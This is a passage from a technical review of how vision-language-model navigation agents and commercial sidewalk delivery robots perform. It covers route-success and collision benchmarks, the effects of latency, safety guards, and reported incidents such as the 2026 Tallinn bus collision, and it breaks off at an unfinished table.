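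Wang and colleagues tried several forms of repair on a subset of 650 CitySeeker routes. Their standard setup gave the models no memory from one step to the next. Adding a record of recent steps raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B's score from 19.9 to 25.4 percent, and letting it consult earlier attempts on the same route raised it to 26.9 percent. Sending it back to an earlier point whenever its confidence dropped raised it only to 21.9 percent. The same rule made a small model, MiniCPM-V-2.6, worse, probably because its confidence was a poor signal of whether it was lost. These gains are useful but fall far short of what the formula gives for an agent that repairs nine errors in ten.

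The formula depends on errors being independent, but on a street they often aren't. A mistake that leaves the agent with an unfamiliar view makes another mistake more likely. If the view doesn't change, for example because a barrier has stopped the agent, the model is likely to make the same choice again. Both effects push the success rate below *pⁿ* when researchers have measured *p* only on decisions made from the correct path.

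Some decisions are also harder than others. WayTrace's errors clustered at maneuvers such as leaving a crosswalk, so a route with six crossings is riskier than one of the same length with none.

Variation between routes, by contrast, raises average success. If *p* is 0.99 on half of the routes and 0.97 on the other half, the average *p* is still 0.98, but average success over 50 decisions is 41 percent instead of 36. This is because the errors are concentrated on the hard routes, so more of the easy ones are completed without any.

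UrbanGround's results suggest that compounding errors only partly explain the failures on long routes. If a long route were a chain of short ones, GPT-5.6-Luna's 81.3 percent success rate on short routes would fall to 5 percent only after about 14 of them. The long routes cover several streets and fit within the same 150 turns, so they probably aren't that long. Unlike the short routes, they also require the agent to plan a path to a place it can't see.

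This kind of failure also happens over short distances. In *Beyond Isolation*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested navigation models indoors on instructions that joined several tasks, such as following a person to a bedroom and then finding the microwave in the kitchen. The human demonstrations averaged 16.7 meters. The models often made progress on individual parts but frequently failed to complete the whole instruction, which Sun and colleagues attribute mainly to poor coordination between the parts.

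### Trials on real sidewalks

Researchers can also train an agent to recover. In *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion*, He, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a policy called MIMIC this way on about 50 hours of remote driving by operators of Coco's robots in several US cities. MIMIC turns camera images, the robot's recent motion and a goal position into waypoints. It is not a VLM and takes no written instructions. The trials of MIMIC are not evidence about the software on Coco's commercial fleet.

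As in DA-Nav, He and colleagues created their own examples of recovery. They converted the recorded video into a 3D scene, shifted the robot off its path, generated the images its camera would have captured there, and trained the policy on the route back. This reduced the average error in the robot's predicted position one second ahead from 0.91 to 0.65 meters for off-course test images, but made little difference for ordinary ones.

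The team then tested MIMIC on a wheeled robot in four places, by day and by night. The routes were 20, 20, 50 and 400 meters long, and a person crossed the robot's path twice on each. For comparison, they also tested CityWalker, a model trained on web videos, both in its original form and after retraining on the Coco recordings.

| Policy | Goals reached | Pedestrians avoided | Interventions on the 400 m route |
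|---|---|---|---|
| CityWalker | 55% | 18% | 19 |
| CityWalker, retrained | 70% | 29% | 11 |
| MIMIC | 90% | 76% | 4 |

MIMIC was clearly the best of the three, but it still failed to avoid about one in four crossing pedestrians. If the intervention counts come from a single run each, a human took over from MIMIC every 100 meters on average, and from the original CityWalker every 21 meters. The long run continued after each intervention, so a model could reach the end of that route with human help.

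The trials were few, and He and colleagues don't report how many runs they made. The percentages of goals reached would fit 20 runs per policy. With 20 runs, MIMIC's 90 percent would mean 18 successes, and its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68 to 99 percent. The range for the retrained CityWalker would overlap with that. The difference in avoiding pedestrians is larger and less likely to be luck, although the pedestrians in the trials crossed on cue.

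The comparison also shows that models with similar results on recordings can perform very differently on the street. When predicting one second ahead on ordinary recordings, MIMIC's preferred path was 34 centimeters from the human driver's, and the retrained CityWalker's was 35 centimeters away. On the long street route, the retrained CityWalker needed nearly three times as many interventions as MIMIC.

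### Drones

In aerial navigation, training a model for the task can greatly raise its score. Cai and colleagues built their AirNav benchmark from detailed 3D scans of Cambridge and Birmingham in England, with 137,000 routes and written instructions. They based their model, AirVLN-R1, on the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reached 1.7 percent of targets in areas held back for testing before it had any further training. Learning to imitate example flights raised this to 40.2 percent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 51.8 percent, the best result on the benchmark. Qwen3-VL-235B, a far larger general-purpose model, reached 5.2 percent without such training.

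Models trained to navigate could therefore do better than the general-purpose models that scored low in UrbanGround. Those low scores still suggest that a developer can't connect an off-the-shelf VLM to a vehicle and expect it to find its way.

AirVLN-R1 still ended an average of 40 meters from its target. It finished close enough to succeed on 51.8 percent of flights but came that close at some point on 62.7 percent, so on about one flight in nine it got near the target and then failed to finish there. When Cai and colleagues removed the part of the training reward for stopping at the right time, the success rate dropped to 47.7 percent.

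AirVLN-R1 completed 53 of 200 tasks, or 26.5 percent, on a physical drone with no extra training. It did better than every other model the researchers flew, including the two older, non-VLM systems, which completed one and two tasks. Half of the tasks took place indoors, so 26.5 percent is not a success rate for flying over city streets.

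## Do agents that reach their destination get there safely?

In most of the tests that checked, agents that reached their destination often did so unsafely. In the test closest to a busy street, agents run by vision-language models reached their goal in 94.4 percent of runs, but reached it without a collision, hazard contact or traffic violation in only 0.7 percent.

Both figures can be true of the same runs because the safe success rate adds a second condition:

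safe success rate = (1/*N*) × Σ *S_i* × *C_i*

As in the formula for SPL, *S_i* is 1 if run *i* reached the goal. *C_i* is 1 if nothing unsafe happened on the way, and 0 otherwise. Suppose an agent makes 50 decisions on a route and has a 10 percent chance of bumping into something at each one. Its chance of avoiding a bump at all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005. If bumps never end a run and the agent's success rate is 94 percent, its safe success rate is about half a percent.

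### A street that keeps moving

The 94.4 and 0.7 percent figures come from *RT-Safe*, which tested eight recent VLMs as delivery agents in a simulated city. Each model attempted the same 36 routes at three traffic densities, with 60, 80 and 100 percent of the simulator's pedestrians, vehicles and other moving objects active, for 108 runs per model and 864 in total.

At each step, the model receives images from its last movement and a current view with seven numbered spots on the ground. It also receives text giving the distance and direction to the next subgoal, the traffic rules and the results of its recent actions. It then chooses a move of one to four meters, a turn, or a wait of one to three seconds. The city keeps running while the model decides.

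| Model | Success | Safe success | Collisions per run | Seconds per decision | Total response time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 3.7% | 19.6 | 4.9 | 4 min |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 96.3% | 0% | 20.9 | 5.9 | 6 min |
| Inkling | 94.4% | 0% | 21.9 | 26.0 | 17 min |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.2% | 0% | 22.4 | 6.6 | 6 min |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 1.9% | 25.6 | 8.4 | 10 min |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.4% | 0% | 27.7 | 11.2 | 12 min |
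| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 91.7% | 0% | 51.4 | 40.4 | 35 min |
| Grok 4.6 | 92.6% | 0% | 59.5 | 40.4 | 41 min |

(The last column multiplies each model's average response time by its average number of decisions.)

Only six of the 864 runs were both successful and safe, four by Sonnet and two by Sol. Heavier traffic raised the average number of collisions per run from 24.4 to 40.7, but the success rate was 94.1 percent in both the lightest and the heaviest traffic.

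Strict scoring accounts for part of the result. Besides collisions and traffic violations, touching a tripping hazard, an oil patch or a puddle makes a run unsafe, although puddles don't affect movement in this simulator. In the heaviest traffic, agents touched an average of 1.79 such hazards per run. If those contacts were independent, only about 17 percent of runs would have had none (*e*^−1.79 ≈ 0.17), so safe success would have been low even without collisions. The simulator can also count one long contact as several collisions, so 40 collisions may involve far fewer than 40 people.

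The success rate is high because *RT-Safe* gives the agent an ordered series of subgoals along sidewalks and crosswalks, so it never has to plan a route. In UrbanGround, where agents had to find their own way, the best model reached 5 percent of distant goals. Success is also easier in *RT-Safe* because only a vehicle collision ends the run at once. An agent that walks into a pedestrian loses six seconds, and if it walks into a building, the simulator returns it to its last clear position.

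### What response time costs

In the heaviest traffic, the researchers also ran a version in which the city paused while the model computed its answer. The success rate was similar, at 91.3 percent with the city paused and 94.1 percent with it running, but collisions rose from 3.31 per run when paused to 40.68 when running. Of these, 34.31 happened while the agent waited for the model's answer. Collisions during the agent's own actions also rose, from 3.31 to 6.38, as would be expected if it was acting on outdated views.

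The share of runs that reached the destination safely fell from 19.8 percent when computing took no time to 0.7 percent with latency. So latency caused most of the collisions, but four in five runs were already unsafe or unsuccessful without it.

Claude Fable 5.1 took an average of 5.8 seconds per decision at its default setting and 51.9 seconds at its highest reasoning setting. In that time, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 meters per second covers:

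- 1.4 × 5.8 ≈ 8 meters
- 1.4 × 51.9 ≈ 73 meters

At the default setting, a person who was eight meters away in the image could be touching the robot by the time it starts to act. At the highest setting, a person touching the robot at that point may not have been in the image at all, and a walk signal may have started and ended since the image was taken. In one recorded step, a model took 5.83 seconds to choose an action, which was to wait for one second.

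Longer reasoning might still pay off if it led to much better moves. Across the eight models, raising the effort from the default to the highest setting reduced collisions during movement slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9 per run. But collisions during computing rose from 34.3 to 56.1, bringing the total from 40.7 to 62.0. No run at the highest setting was both successful and safe. Two models show why the effect varies:

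| Model and effort | Seconds per decision | Decisions per run | Collisions while computing | Collisions while acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable, low | 2.8 | 113.6 | 19.3 | 6.0 |
| Fable, default | 5.8 | 56.3 | 13.6 | 5.4 |
| Fable, highest | 51.9 | 51.6 | 60.7 | 4.2 |
| Sol, default | 10.2 | 72.9 | 29.2 | 7.5 |
| Sol, medium | 9.3 | 60.2 | 24.6 | 3.6 |
| Sol, highest | 13.0 | 53.8 | 29.0 | 2.5 |

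At low effort, Fable made each decision in half the time it took at the default setting but needed twice as many decisions, so its total computing time was about the same. At the highest setting, it needed almost as many decisions as at the default, and each took nine times as long. Sol is an exception to the general pattern. It had fewer collisions at its highest setting than at its default because it needed far fewer decisions and each took only a little longer.

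Total computing time therefore matters more than the speed of a single answer. Across the eight models, response time multiplied by the number of decisions accounts for 93 percent of the variation in collisions, compared with 78 percent for response time alone. Eight models is a small sample, and a correlation doesn't prove the cause. The comparison with the paused city is stronger evidence because it uses the same models on the same routes.

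The instructions also differed in that comparison. Agents in the running city were told that longer moves carry more risk, so they made shorter moves and needed about 60 decisions per run instead of 46, which gave pedestrians more time to reach them. The simulated pedestrians also follow scripts, while real people would often step around a robot that had stopped. On a real sidewalk, the same agent would therefore probably have fewer than the 34 collisions per run that happened while it was computing.

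### Would a faster layer prevent the collisions?

The agents in *RT-Safe* have no fast layer to steer them between answers, so they can't move out of the way during that time. One objection is that nobody would build a delivery robot this way. WayTrace, for example, has a fast layer that keeps steering while its VLMs compute.

Peng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Brain, Fast Planner*, tested this objection on a four-wheeled delivery robot. A small planner on the robot proposes 64 short paths at each step and scores them. The system draws the 18 best on the camera image, and a VLM on a remote server picks one. The answer usually takes 1.5 to 3 seconds to arrive over a mobile connection, so the researchers compared several ways of using it:

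| What the robot follows | Human takeovers per 100 m | Longest stretch without a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| The VLM's last choice, until a new one arrives | 8.15 | 27 m |
| The planner alone | 3.49 | 88 m |
| A blend of the two | 0.87 | 112 m |

The robot did worse with the VLM in direct control than with no VLM. It did best when the VLM's choice only influenced the planner. In the blended version, the probability of choosing path *i* is:

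*p*(*i*) = (1 − *α*) × *p*_planner(*i*) + *α* × *p*_VLM(*i*)

*α* = *λ*/(*λ* + 1) × *e*^(−Δ*t*/*τ*)

*p*_planner comes from the planner's scores, and *p*_VLM is higher for paths that resemble the VLM's choice. *λ* sets how much influence the VLM has, Δ*t* is the age of its answer, and *τ* sets how fast that influence fades, typically over three to five seconds. With *λ* = 1 and *τ* = 4 seconds, a two-second-old answer gets a weight of 0.30 and an eight-second-old answer gets 0.07. An answer that took 51.9 seconds, like Fable's at its highest setting, would have practically no influence. This protects the robot from outdated advice, but it also means that a slow model adds little.

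In a trial on five routes, a person still had to take over about once every 115 meters, when the robot was about to leave the sidewalk, hit something or otherwise become unsafe. Peng and colleagues argue that any path the VLM picks is safe because the planner has already checked it for obstacles. But in one of their recorded scenes, the VLM's output described four of the proposed paths as leading toward a pedestrian.

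In *TIC-VLA*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a fast policy to allow for the delay in the output of a vision-language model (VLM). Ten times a second, the policy receives the current image, the VLM's most recent internal state, the age of that state, and how far the robot has moved since. In 85 simulated tests, mostly set indoors, the robot reached the goal in 55 percent of runs and collided in 28 percent. When its control had to wait for the VLM, the robot reached the goal in 33 percent and collided in 41 percent.

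The faster design collided about as often when the VLM's delay was longer, which supports the objection. But more than a quarter of runs still included a collision, so slow reasoning was not the only cause. In Huang and colleagues' trials on a real robot dog, the system completed 17 of 20 runs with a VLM that took 3.4 seconds to answer. They counted a run as a failure if someone had to step in to prevent a collision.

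Fast models also struggle with pedestrians. *SidewalkBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested nine navigation models that take in one to 20 images a second, only one of them built on a VLM. A run in this simulator fails if the robot hits anything or leaves the permitted area, so the success rate is close to a safe success rate. On short routes over a crosswalk with pedestrians, the nine models averaged 3.8 percent and the best reached 13.6 percent. The average was 1.7 percent when a pedestrian gestured for the robot to stop.

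On routes longer than 100 meters, the best model failed 0.68 times per 100 meters. At that rate, a two-kilometer delivery would need almost 14 human takeovers. Liu and colleagues, some of whom work at Coco, do not identify any of the nine models as the software on Coco's commercial robots.

A fast collision-avoidance layer can prevent many of the collisions that happen while a vision-language model computes, so a delivery robot should not be expected to have 40 collisions per run. But the models that could serve as that layer still often fail around people, at least in simulation.

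### Training for the delay

Liu and colleagues gave one of their models extra training in simulated crossings, which raised its success rate there from 13.6 to 69 percent. In a small trial on real crossings, its success rate rose from zero to 40 percent.

*RT-Safe* includes a similar experiment with a VLM, Qwen3.5-4B, in which every decision took three seconds. The researchers first recorded 105 runs by a planning program that had data hidden from the VLM, such as each pedestrian's speed. One version of the VLM learned to copy the program's actions. Others learned by offline reinforcement learning, which uses rewards attached to recorded runs instead of fresh trial and error. For the last version, the researchers added 120 runs by an earlier trained version, including its failures.

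The reward gives one point per meter of progress and subtracts ten for each collision while the agent is acting, five for each collision while it is computing, and ten for each traffic violation. Hitting someone while moving cancels ten meters of progress. Unlike the reward used to train UrbanVLA, this one directly penalizes crossing on red.

| Version of Qwen3.5-4B | Success | Collisions per 100 m |
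|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 25.0% | 17.8 |
| Copies the planning program | 87.5% | 6.7 |
| Offline reinforcement learning, program's runs only | 78.1% | 3.7 |
| Offline reinforcement learning, with the model's own runs added | 87.5% | 2.0 |

The best version collided about a ninth as often as the untrained model. Its own runs probably helped because they put it in situations that the expert program rarely encountered, much like the recovery examples that other researchers created for DA-Nav and MIMIC.

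These results come from only 32 runs per version, on two new maps in the lightest traffic. The best version still averaged 1.6 collisions per run, and vehicles hit it in about one in eight runs. The researchers do not report its safe success rate.

The version that copied the program also had trouble at traffic signals, where it gave waiting and walking almost equal probability, with a slight preference for waiting. When it always took the likelier action, it sometimes waited forever, and its success rate was 34.4 percent. Choosing at random according to the probabilities raised this to 87.5 percent, but it left the timing of the crossing partly to chance, which is a poor way to decide when to cross.

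### Contact without crowds

Agents also bump into things when nothing around them is moving. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) tested six published agents on R2R-CE, the simulated indoor benchmark that Mistral used. Depending on the agent, 38.5 to 56.8 percent of successful runs included contact with a wall, furniture or another boundary. The paper's benchmark, VLN-SAFE, records a contact when the simulator cuts short an agent's forward step. It doesn't measure the force of an impact, so these figures don't show how many contacts would cause damage.

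OmniNav had the highest success rate but also the highest share of successes with contact. It reached the goal in 67.5 percent of runs but did so without contact in only 29 percent. ETP-R1 succeeded slightly less often, at 64.6 percent, but managed 38 percent without contact. Ranking by success rate would therefore put the wrong agent first for anyone who wants to avoid contact with objects.

In the usual setup, an agent that hits a wall slides along it and continues, as in many video games. When Pham and colleagues turned sliding off, so that a blocked step left the agent at or near the same spot, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points. Only three of the papers they surveyed state which setting they used, so published scores on this benchmark, including Mistral's, are hard to interpret without that detail. A real robot that drives into a wall may scrape along it or stop, and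 may break something.

Some tests detect collisions by checking whether the agent has stopped moving. When the simulator let agents slide along obstacles, this method missed contact in 78 to 88 percent of the runs where contact occurred.

Pham and colleagues then looked for a warning sign that could prevent collisions. The agents' own scores for their possible actions predicted collisions poorly, with an accuracy of 0.30 to 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Depth images reached 0.76 to 0.83. An agent can therefore give a high score to a step that takes it into a table.

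One guard for navigation agents checks every forward step before the agent takes it. It blocks a step if depth images show that the step would bring the agent within five centimeters of an obstacle, or if the step has already failed from the same position. After blocking a step, the guard turns the agent toward the nearest clear heading, moves it one step and hands back control. The agent needs no retraining.

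With sliding off, the guard changed the results as follows:

| Agent | Success without guard | Success with guard | Contact-free success without guard | Contact-free success with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNav | 31.4% | 60.7% | 16.2% | 27.0% |
| ETP-R1 | 50.5% | 57.4% | 29.1% | 39.2% |
| StreamVLN | 27.7% | 50.1% | 22.8% | 29.7% |

Across five agents, the guard removed 62 to 98 percent of the steps that ended in contact. Most of the gain in success came from freeing agents that would otherwise have kept pushing against the same obstacle. The number of separate contacts did not always fall, and for ETP-R1 it stayed at about 2.6 per run, because the guard often turned one long push into several short ones. With sliding on, the guard barely changed success rates but raised contact-free success by 4 to 12 percentage points.

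Better detection of where ETP-R1 can move could raise contact-free success much further. With perfect information, the guard raised it to 61.3 percent. The real guard needs depth images from all around the robot, and nobody has yet tested it on a physical robot or among moving people.

### Signs and signals

A depth image can show that a path is clear of obstacles, but not whether the agent is allowed to take it. In the heaviest traffic, the agents in *RT-Safe* entered a crossing without a walk signal 52 times in 288 runs. They did this far less often than they collided with people, perhaps partly because their instructions spelled out the traffic rules. Latency doesn't seem to be the main reason for these violations, since they were slightly more common when the city was paused.

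The simulator sends a vehicle toward the crossing after each violation. Those vehicles hit the agent 17 times, causing all 17 failures to reach the goal. Every failure therefore followed a crossing without a walk signal, but because the simulator stages the traffic, the number of collisions doesn't measure the odds of being hit on a real street.

Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-VLN*, tested whether agents obey signs that close a route or forbid a turn. They used an image generator to add signs, drawn from 177 types, to street panoramas from an existing navigation benchmark, choosing places where a restriction would disrupt many routes. The test has four levels, with restrictions affecting 31 percent of the written routes at the lowest level and 91 percent at the highest.

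The four navigation models in this test are older than those in *RT-Safe*. FLAME was the most successful at the lowest level, where it completed 24.4 percent of routes. At the highest level, it completed 9.0 percent. Its violation rate, the number of violations relative to the number of steps near a restriction, was between 21 and 42 percent depending on the level. These models had learned to follow written directions, so the results are better evidence of the limits of that training than of whether a current VLM can read a "no entry" sign.

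The researchers also built an add-on that checks the agent's next move. A small detector finds possible signs, which the system enlarges and matches to a list of known rules. A VLM then decides whether the move is allowed. If it isn't, the add-on picks a legal one and plans a detour. At the third level, the add-on cut FLAME's violation rate from 41.8 to 22.5 percent and raised its completion rate from 11.4 to 17.4 percent.

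The detour planning matters as much as the sign reading. At the highest level, a version without it broke slightly fewer rules but completed 6.5 percent of routes, versus 9.9 percent for the full add-on. The list of rules covers all 177 sign types in the collection, so the test does not show how the add-on would handle an unfamiliar sign, such as a handwritten notice taped to a barrier.

Checking for signs slows the agent at the steps where a mistake could be dangerous. FLAME alone takes about a tenth of a second per step. With the add-on, it averages 1.2 seconds, and 3.9 seconds when the detector finds a possible sign. A smaller version of the add-on takes 0.9 seconds at such steps but prevents fewer violations. Wen and colleagues tested both versions on still panoramas, where the delay has no consequences, but a pedestrian on a street would walk more than five meters in 3.9 seconds.

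## What has gone wrong with robots on sidewalks?

Since 2020, sidewalk robots have reportedly entered a road against a red light, knocked a pedestrian down, become stranded on a railroad crossing and crowded a sidewalk. The case that injured the most people, up to nine bus passengers, happened in Tallinn, Estonia, on October 26, 2026. Reports of these cases don't identify the models that steered the robots, so no vision-language model (VLM) is known to have been involved, and the cases are evidence only about commercial fleets.

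The reported failures are also a skewed sample, because a failure is more likely to be reported if someone films it or gets hurt. Four days after the Tallinn collision, Jokela (2026), in *Moottorin lukijat kertovat*, published Finnish motorists' accounts of hazards from food-delivery robots, including one that compared the robots to a drunk person. Such anecdotes can point to a problem but can't show how common it is.

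### The Tallinn collision

The robot was a Starship machine that made deliveries for Bolt, an Estonian ride-hailing and delivery company. Accounts differ on who operated it. *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* (Kaper, 2026) describes it as Bolt's. *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in The Machine Record's public register of robot incidents, names Starship as the operator.

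Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026) gives the time and place, and Andrés (2026), in *Un robot de reparto provoca un accidente con nueve heridos en Tallin*, adds the state of the signals. Together with Kaper's description of the video, they give this sequence:

1. At about 6 p.m. on a Monday, after dark, the robot came from Tehnika Street to the crossing where Tehnika and Luise streets meet.
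2. It entered the crossing on red while a city bus approached on green.
3. The bus driver braked sharply, and standing passengers fell.
4. The bus still hit the robot and pushed it across the road, as a camera on the bus recorded.

The figure of up to nine injured comes from the city's transport company, Tallinn Transport (TLT). The Machine Record classes the injuries as minor.

The people who were hurt were inside the bus and fell when it braked, so they might have fallen even if the driver had stopped just short of the robot. By contrast, when a delivery robot ran into the wheel of a turning bus in Tallinn in April 2020, the collision injured nobody, according to Daily Baltic. Tests that count only an agent's own collisions can miss injuries caused by braking. For example, the simulator in *RT-Safe* would record the 2026 event as one vehicle hitting the agent, but would have recorded nothing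 if the bus had stopped in time.

Starship's chief operating officer, Pepe Aaviksoo, gave three reasons for the error, which Andrés reports:

- It was dark.
- An illuminated advertisement stood behind the traffic signal.
- The lights for pedestrians and the lights for cars were in the same line of sight.

Reports differ on what was wrong with the robot. Andrés writes that Aaviksoo acknowledged a fault in its sensitivity to light. According to 凤凰网's *送货无人车闯红灯致9人受伤，Starship公司甩锅广告牌、否认肇事逃逸* (2026), a Chinese report based on Kaper's newspaper, El Cronista, the robot's light sensor did not work properly. A broken sensor would affect one robot, while poor recognition of signals at night could affect every robot that runs the same software. Starship's response better fits a software problem. The company announced software changes, according to the AI Incident Database's *Starship Technologies* page,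 and kept its robots away from the junction while it investigated, according to The Machine Record.

The explanation is plausible, since a signal lamp across a road takes up a small part of a camera image and is harder to pick out against a bright panel. Aaviksoo's claim that the situation was exceptional is less convincing. Darkness at 6 p.m. is normal in Tallinn in late October, and illuminated advertisements and closely spaced signals are common in cities. The exact combination may be rare, but a fleet that makes more than 125,000 crossings a day will meet many rare combinations.

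The three reasons also explain only why the robot misread the signal, not whether it detected the bus. Detecting the bus could have served as a second check, but this is difficult because a robot moving at 1.4 meters per second needs five seconds to cross a seven-meter road, and a bus at 50 kilometers per hour covers about 70 meters in that time. To cross safely without relying on the signal, the robot would have to detect the bus from that distance in the dark and estimate its speed.

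### What the robot did after the collision

TLT and Starship gave different accounts of what happened next. A TLT official told the Estonian public broadcaster ERR, "The robot fled, if you can put it that way" (Wilkins, 2026, *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*). According to ERR's own report, *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn* (Loštšin, 2026), the robot left before the police arrived. TLT added that leaving without meeting the legal duties of someone involved in an accident may be an offense.

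Starship denied that this was a hit-and-run. According to The Machine Record, the company's telemetry (the data a robot sends back as it drives) showed that the robot first left the roadway, then waited several minutes in a safe place next to it. 凤凰网 instead reports that the robot stayed at the scene for about ten minutes before it contacted a support team and left the roadway. The order matters because a robot standing in a traffic lane for ten minutes is a hazard, while one waiting beside the road may not be.

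TLT's and Starship's accounts could both be true, since the robot may have waited several minutes and still left before the police came. Knowing when the robot drove off and when the police arrived would settle much of the dispute. Starship's telemetry should show when the robot left.

Outsiders often depend on the operator for this kind of evidence. After a Starship robot hit the front bumper of a car waiting at a stoplight in Frisco, Texas, in 2020, the company reportedly refused to release its video of the crash, according to the AI Incident Database. In Tallinn, the bus's own camera provided an independent recording of at least the impact.

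Reports available by early November included no findings from the police inquiry. Andrei Novikov, a member of TLT's management board, said the day after the collision that the police would look into why the robot drove away, and Andrés described the investigation as still open on November 2. The Machine Record's latest source on the case dates from November 8, and the register links to no document from a regulator or court. The company's signal explanation and TLT's suggestion of an offense therefore remain unconfirmed.

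Estonia's rules admitting delivery robots to traffic included a way to trace them. Each robot had to display an identification number and its user's name and telephone number, according to the law firm NJORD's note *Eesti idufirma Starship Technologies pakirobot lubati liiklusesse*. NJORD concluded that whoever holds the robot is responsible as its driver, much like the driver of a car. But a car driver can walk over to the bus and ask whether anyone is hurt. A robot's cameras would have shown little of the passengers on the floor, so the operator would have had to learn about them some other way.

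### Two accounts of a knockdown in Arizona

In Arizona, a 73-year-old woman is suing Starship. She alleges that one of its robots pushed her to the ground and rammed her repeatedly as she tried to get up, according to Wilkins. Wilkins reports no ruling on the claim.

A similar event happened at Arizona State University in September 2023, and 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize* made the police report public a year later. According to the excerpt reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a Starship robot ran into a university employee after "abruptly changing direction", and she fell and was hurt. In the database's own summary, the robot reversed into her, then moved toward her again while she was still on the ground. A Starship employee who spoke to the police asked for her contact details so that he could offer her the company's insurance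 information and promo codes.

Both accounts involve the same state, the same company and a second approach, but that doesn't establish that they describe the same event. The police report is stronger evidence than a one-sentence summary of a lawsuit because it predates the press coverage, but it doesn't establish the cause. The AI Incident Database describes the robot as "semi-autonomous", so either software or a remote operator could have chosen the movement.

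The second approach, if it happened as described, is the more worrying part. A robot can hit someone who steps behind it at the wrong moment, even if its sensors work well. But driving toward a person who is already on the ground suggests that the robot either did not detect her or detected her and its software resumed the route anyway.

### Robots in the way

On August 31, 2026, a woman running in Chicago filmed a group of Coco delivery robots clustered on the sidewalk. Coco apologized and blamed a "sidewalk deployment error" that made several robots reroute simultaneously as they left their station to start the day, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). The report mentions no injuries.

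The incident was minor, but it shows that robots in a fleet don't fail independently. Suppose each of six robots has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going to the wrong place on a given morning. If their errors were independent, the chance of all six doing so together would be:

0.001⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Six robots that rarely fail, and fail independently, would almost never all go wrong on the same morning. If they instead take their routes from one dispatch system that fails on one morning in 1,000, all six go wrong together that often. Coco's statement does not specify whether the error was in a dispatch instruction, a map or the robots' software, but any of these could affect many machines at once.

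A group of robots could also fill a narrow sidewalk, though pedestrians can usually get around one. Delivery robots in one Seoul district are about 55 centimeters wide, so three side by side take up 1.65 meters.

Connections between robots can also help fix problems. Starship could keep its whole fleet away from the junction in Tallinn because it controls the robots' routes centrally, though such control can spread mistakes as well as corrections.

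A single robot can cause trouble by stopping in the wrong place. Stopping is normally a sidewalk robot's safe state, but on a railroad track it is one of the most dangerous things the robot can do. In March 2022, a Starship robot at Oregon State University reportedly got stranded on a railroad crossing, where a freight train ran it over. That April, another Starship robot reportedly got stuck in a planter and fell down stairs at the University of California, Los Angeles. The AI Incident Database lists the university and the freight train's crew as the parties harmed in Oregon, and Starship as the party harmed at UCLA.

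### How pedestrians make room

Most encounters with sidewalk robots end without contact, often because pedestrians avoid the robot. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent a week in each of two Seoul districts, walking alongside commercial delivery robots throughout the working day and interviewing people along the way. One district is a crowded center with about 650,000 commuters and visitors a day. The other is a newer area of offices and apartments on the edge of the city. Robots had operated in both for more than a year, so they were no longer a novelty.

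In both districts, people consistently gave way to the robots, which rarely moved aside first. When a person stood in its way, a robot sounded a car horn or played the polite recorded request that gives the paper its title. The robots made no sound when a banner, a box, a dog or another robot blocked them, so they could evidently distinguish people from other obstacles.

In the crowded district, people walked fast and looked straight ahead or talked on the phone, and few looked down at the knee-high robots. Near-collisions and last-second sidesteps were frequent. At lunchtime, the robots often stopped and honked, and office workers heading out complained that the robots were in the way. Some office workers patted them on the way back. Outside busy hours, the robots moved smoothly.

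Cheon and Shin present these findings as partial, because their paper's main purpose is to describe the method. They don't count near-collisions or say how many ended in contact. In the crowded district, a company employee also watched the robots from a distance.

Even so, the study suggests a problem with judging a robot by how seldom it hits people. An encounter ends in contact only if both sides fail to avoid it. If the two failures are independent, then:

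chance of contact = (1 − *r*) × (1 − *h*)

Here *r* is the chance that the robot avoids the person, and *h* is the chance that the person avoids the robot. MIMIC, the research policy that He and colleagues trained on recordings from Coco's robots, avoided 76 percent of the pedestrians who crossed its path, so *r* = 0.76. With that value:

- If people step aside 99 percent of the time, contact happens in 0.24 × 0.01 = 0.24 percent of encounters, or about 1 in 400.
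- If a person never notices the robot, contact happens in 24 percent of encounters, or about 1 in 4.

The robot is equally good in both cases, but it is a hundred times more likely to hit the second person. A good record among office workers who can see and sidestep a robot is weak evidence that it is safe for someone who can't.

### Disabled pedestrians

These problems matter most for people who use wheelchairs or are blind. Cheon and Shin cite an earlier study of a robot pilot on city sidewalks, in which researchers watched encounters, interviewed residents and found that the robots caused distractions, obstructions and accessibility problems. In their summary, Cheon and Shin don't say how many such problems there were or describe any individual case. None of the incidents above is known to have involved a robot blocking a wheelchair user or a blind pedestrian, but this is weak reassurance,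 because there is usually no police report or video when someone turns back at a blocked ramp.

The behavior seen in Seoul suggests how a robot could cause trouble without touching anyone. Its horn and recorded voice are meant to make people move, but they work only if the person can hear them, work out where the robot is and find room to get out of its way. A deaf pedestrian may miss them, and a blind pedestrian may hear them without knowing which side is clear. A wheelchair user on a narrow sidewalk may have to back up to the last ramp, and could be stuck in the road if a robot is waiting on a curb ramp for the signal to change.

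Cheon and Shin also noticed that tactile paving, the raised pattern that blind pedestrians follow with a cane or their feet, affected the robots' movement. A robot that slows down or gets stuck there could be in a blind person's way. This is an inference from how the robots behaved, and the Seoul study doesn't report any such case.

### Would better scene understanding have helped?

The cases fall into five mechanisms. Better understanding of a scene, which is the main attraction of VLMs, could plausibly help with each, but it could also make some failures worse:

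| Mechanism | Cases | How it could help | How it could hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
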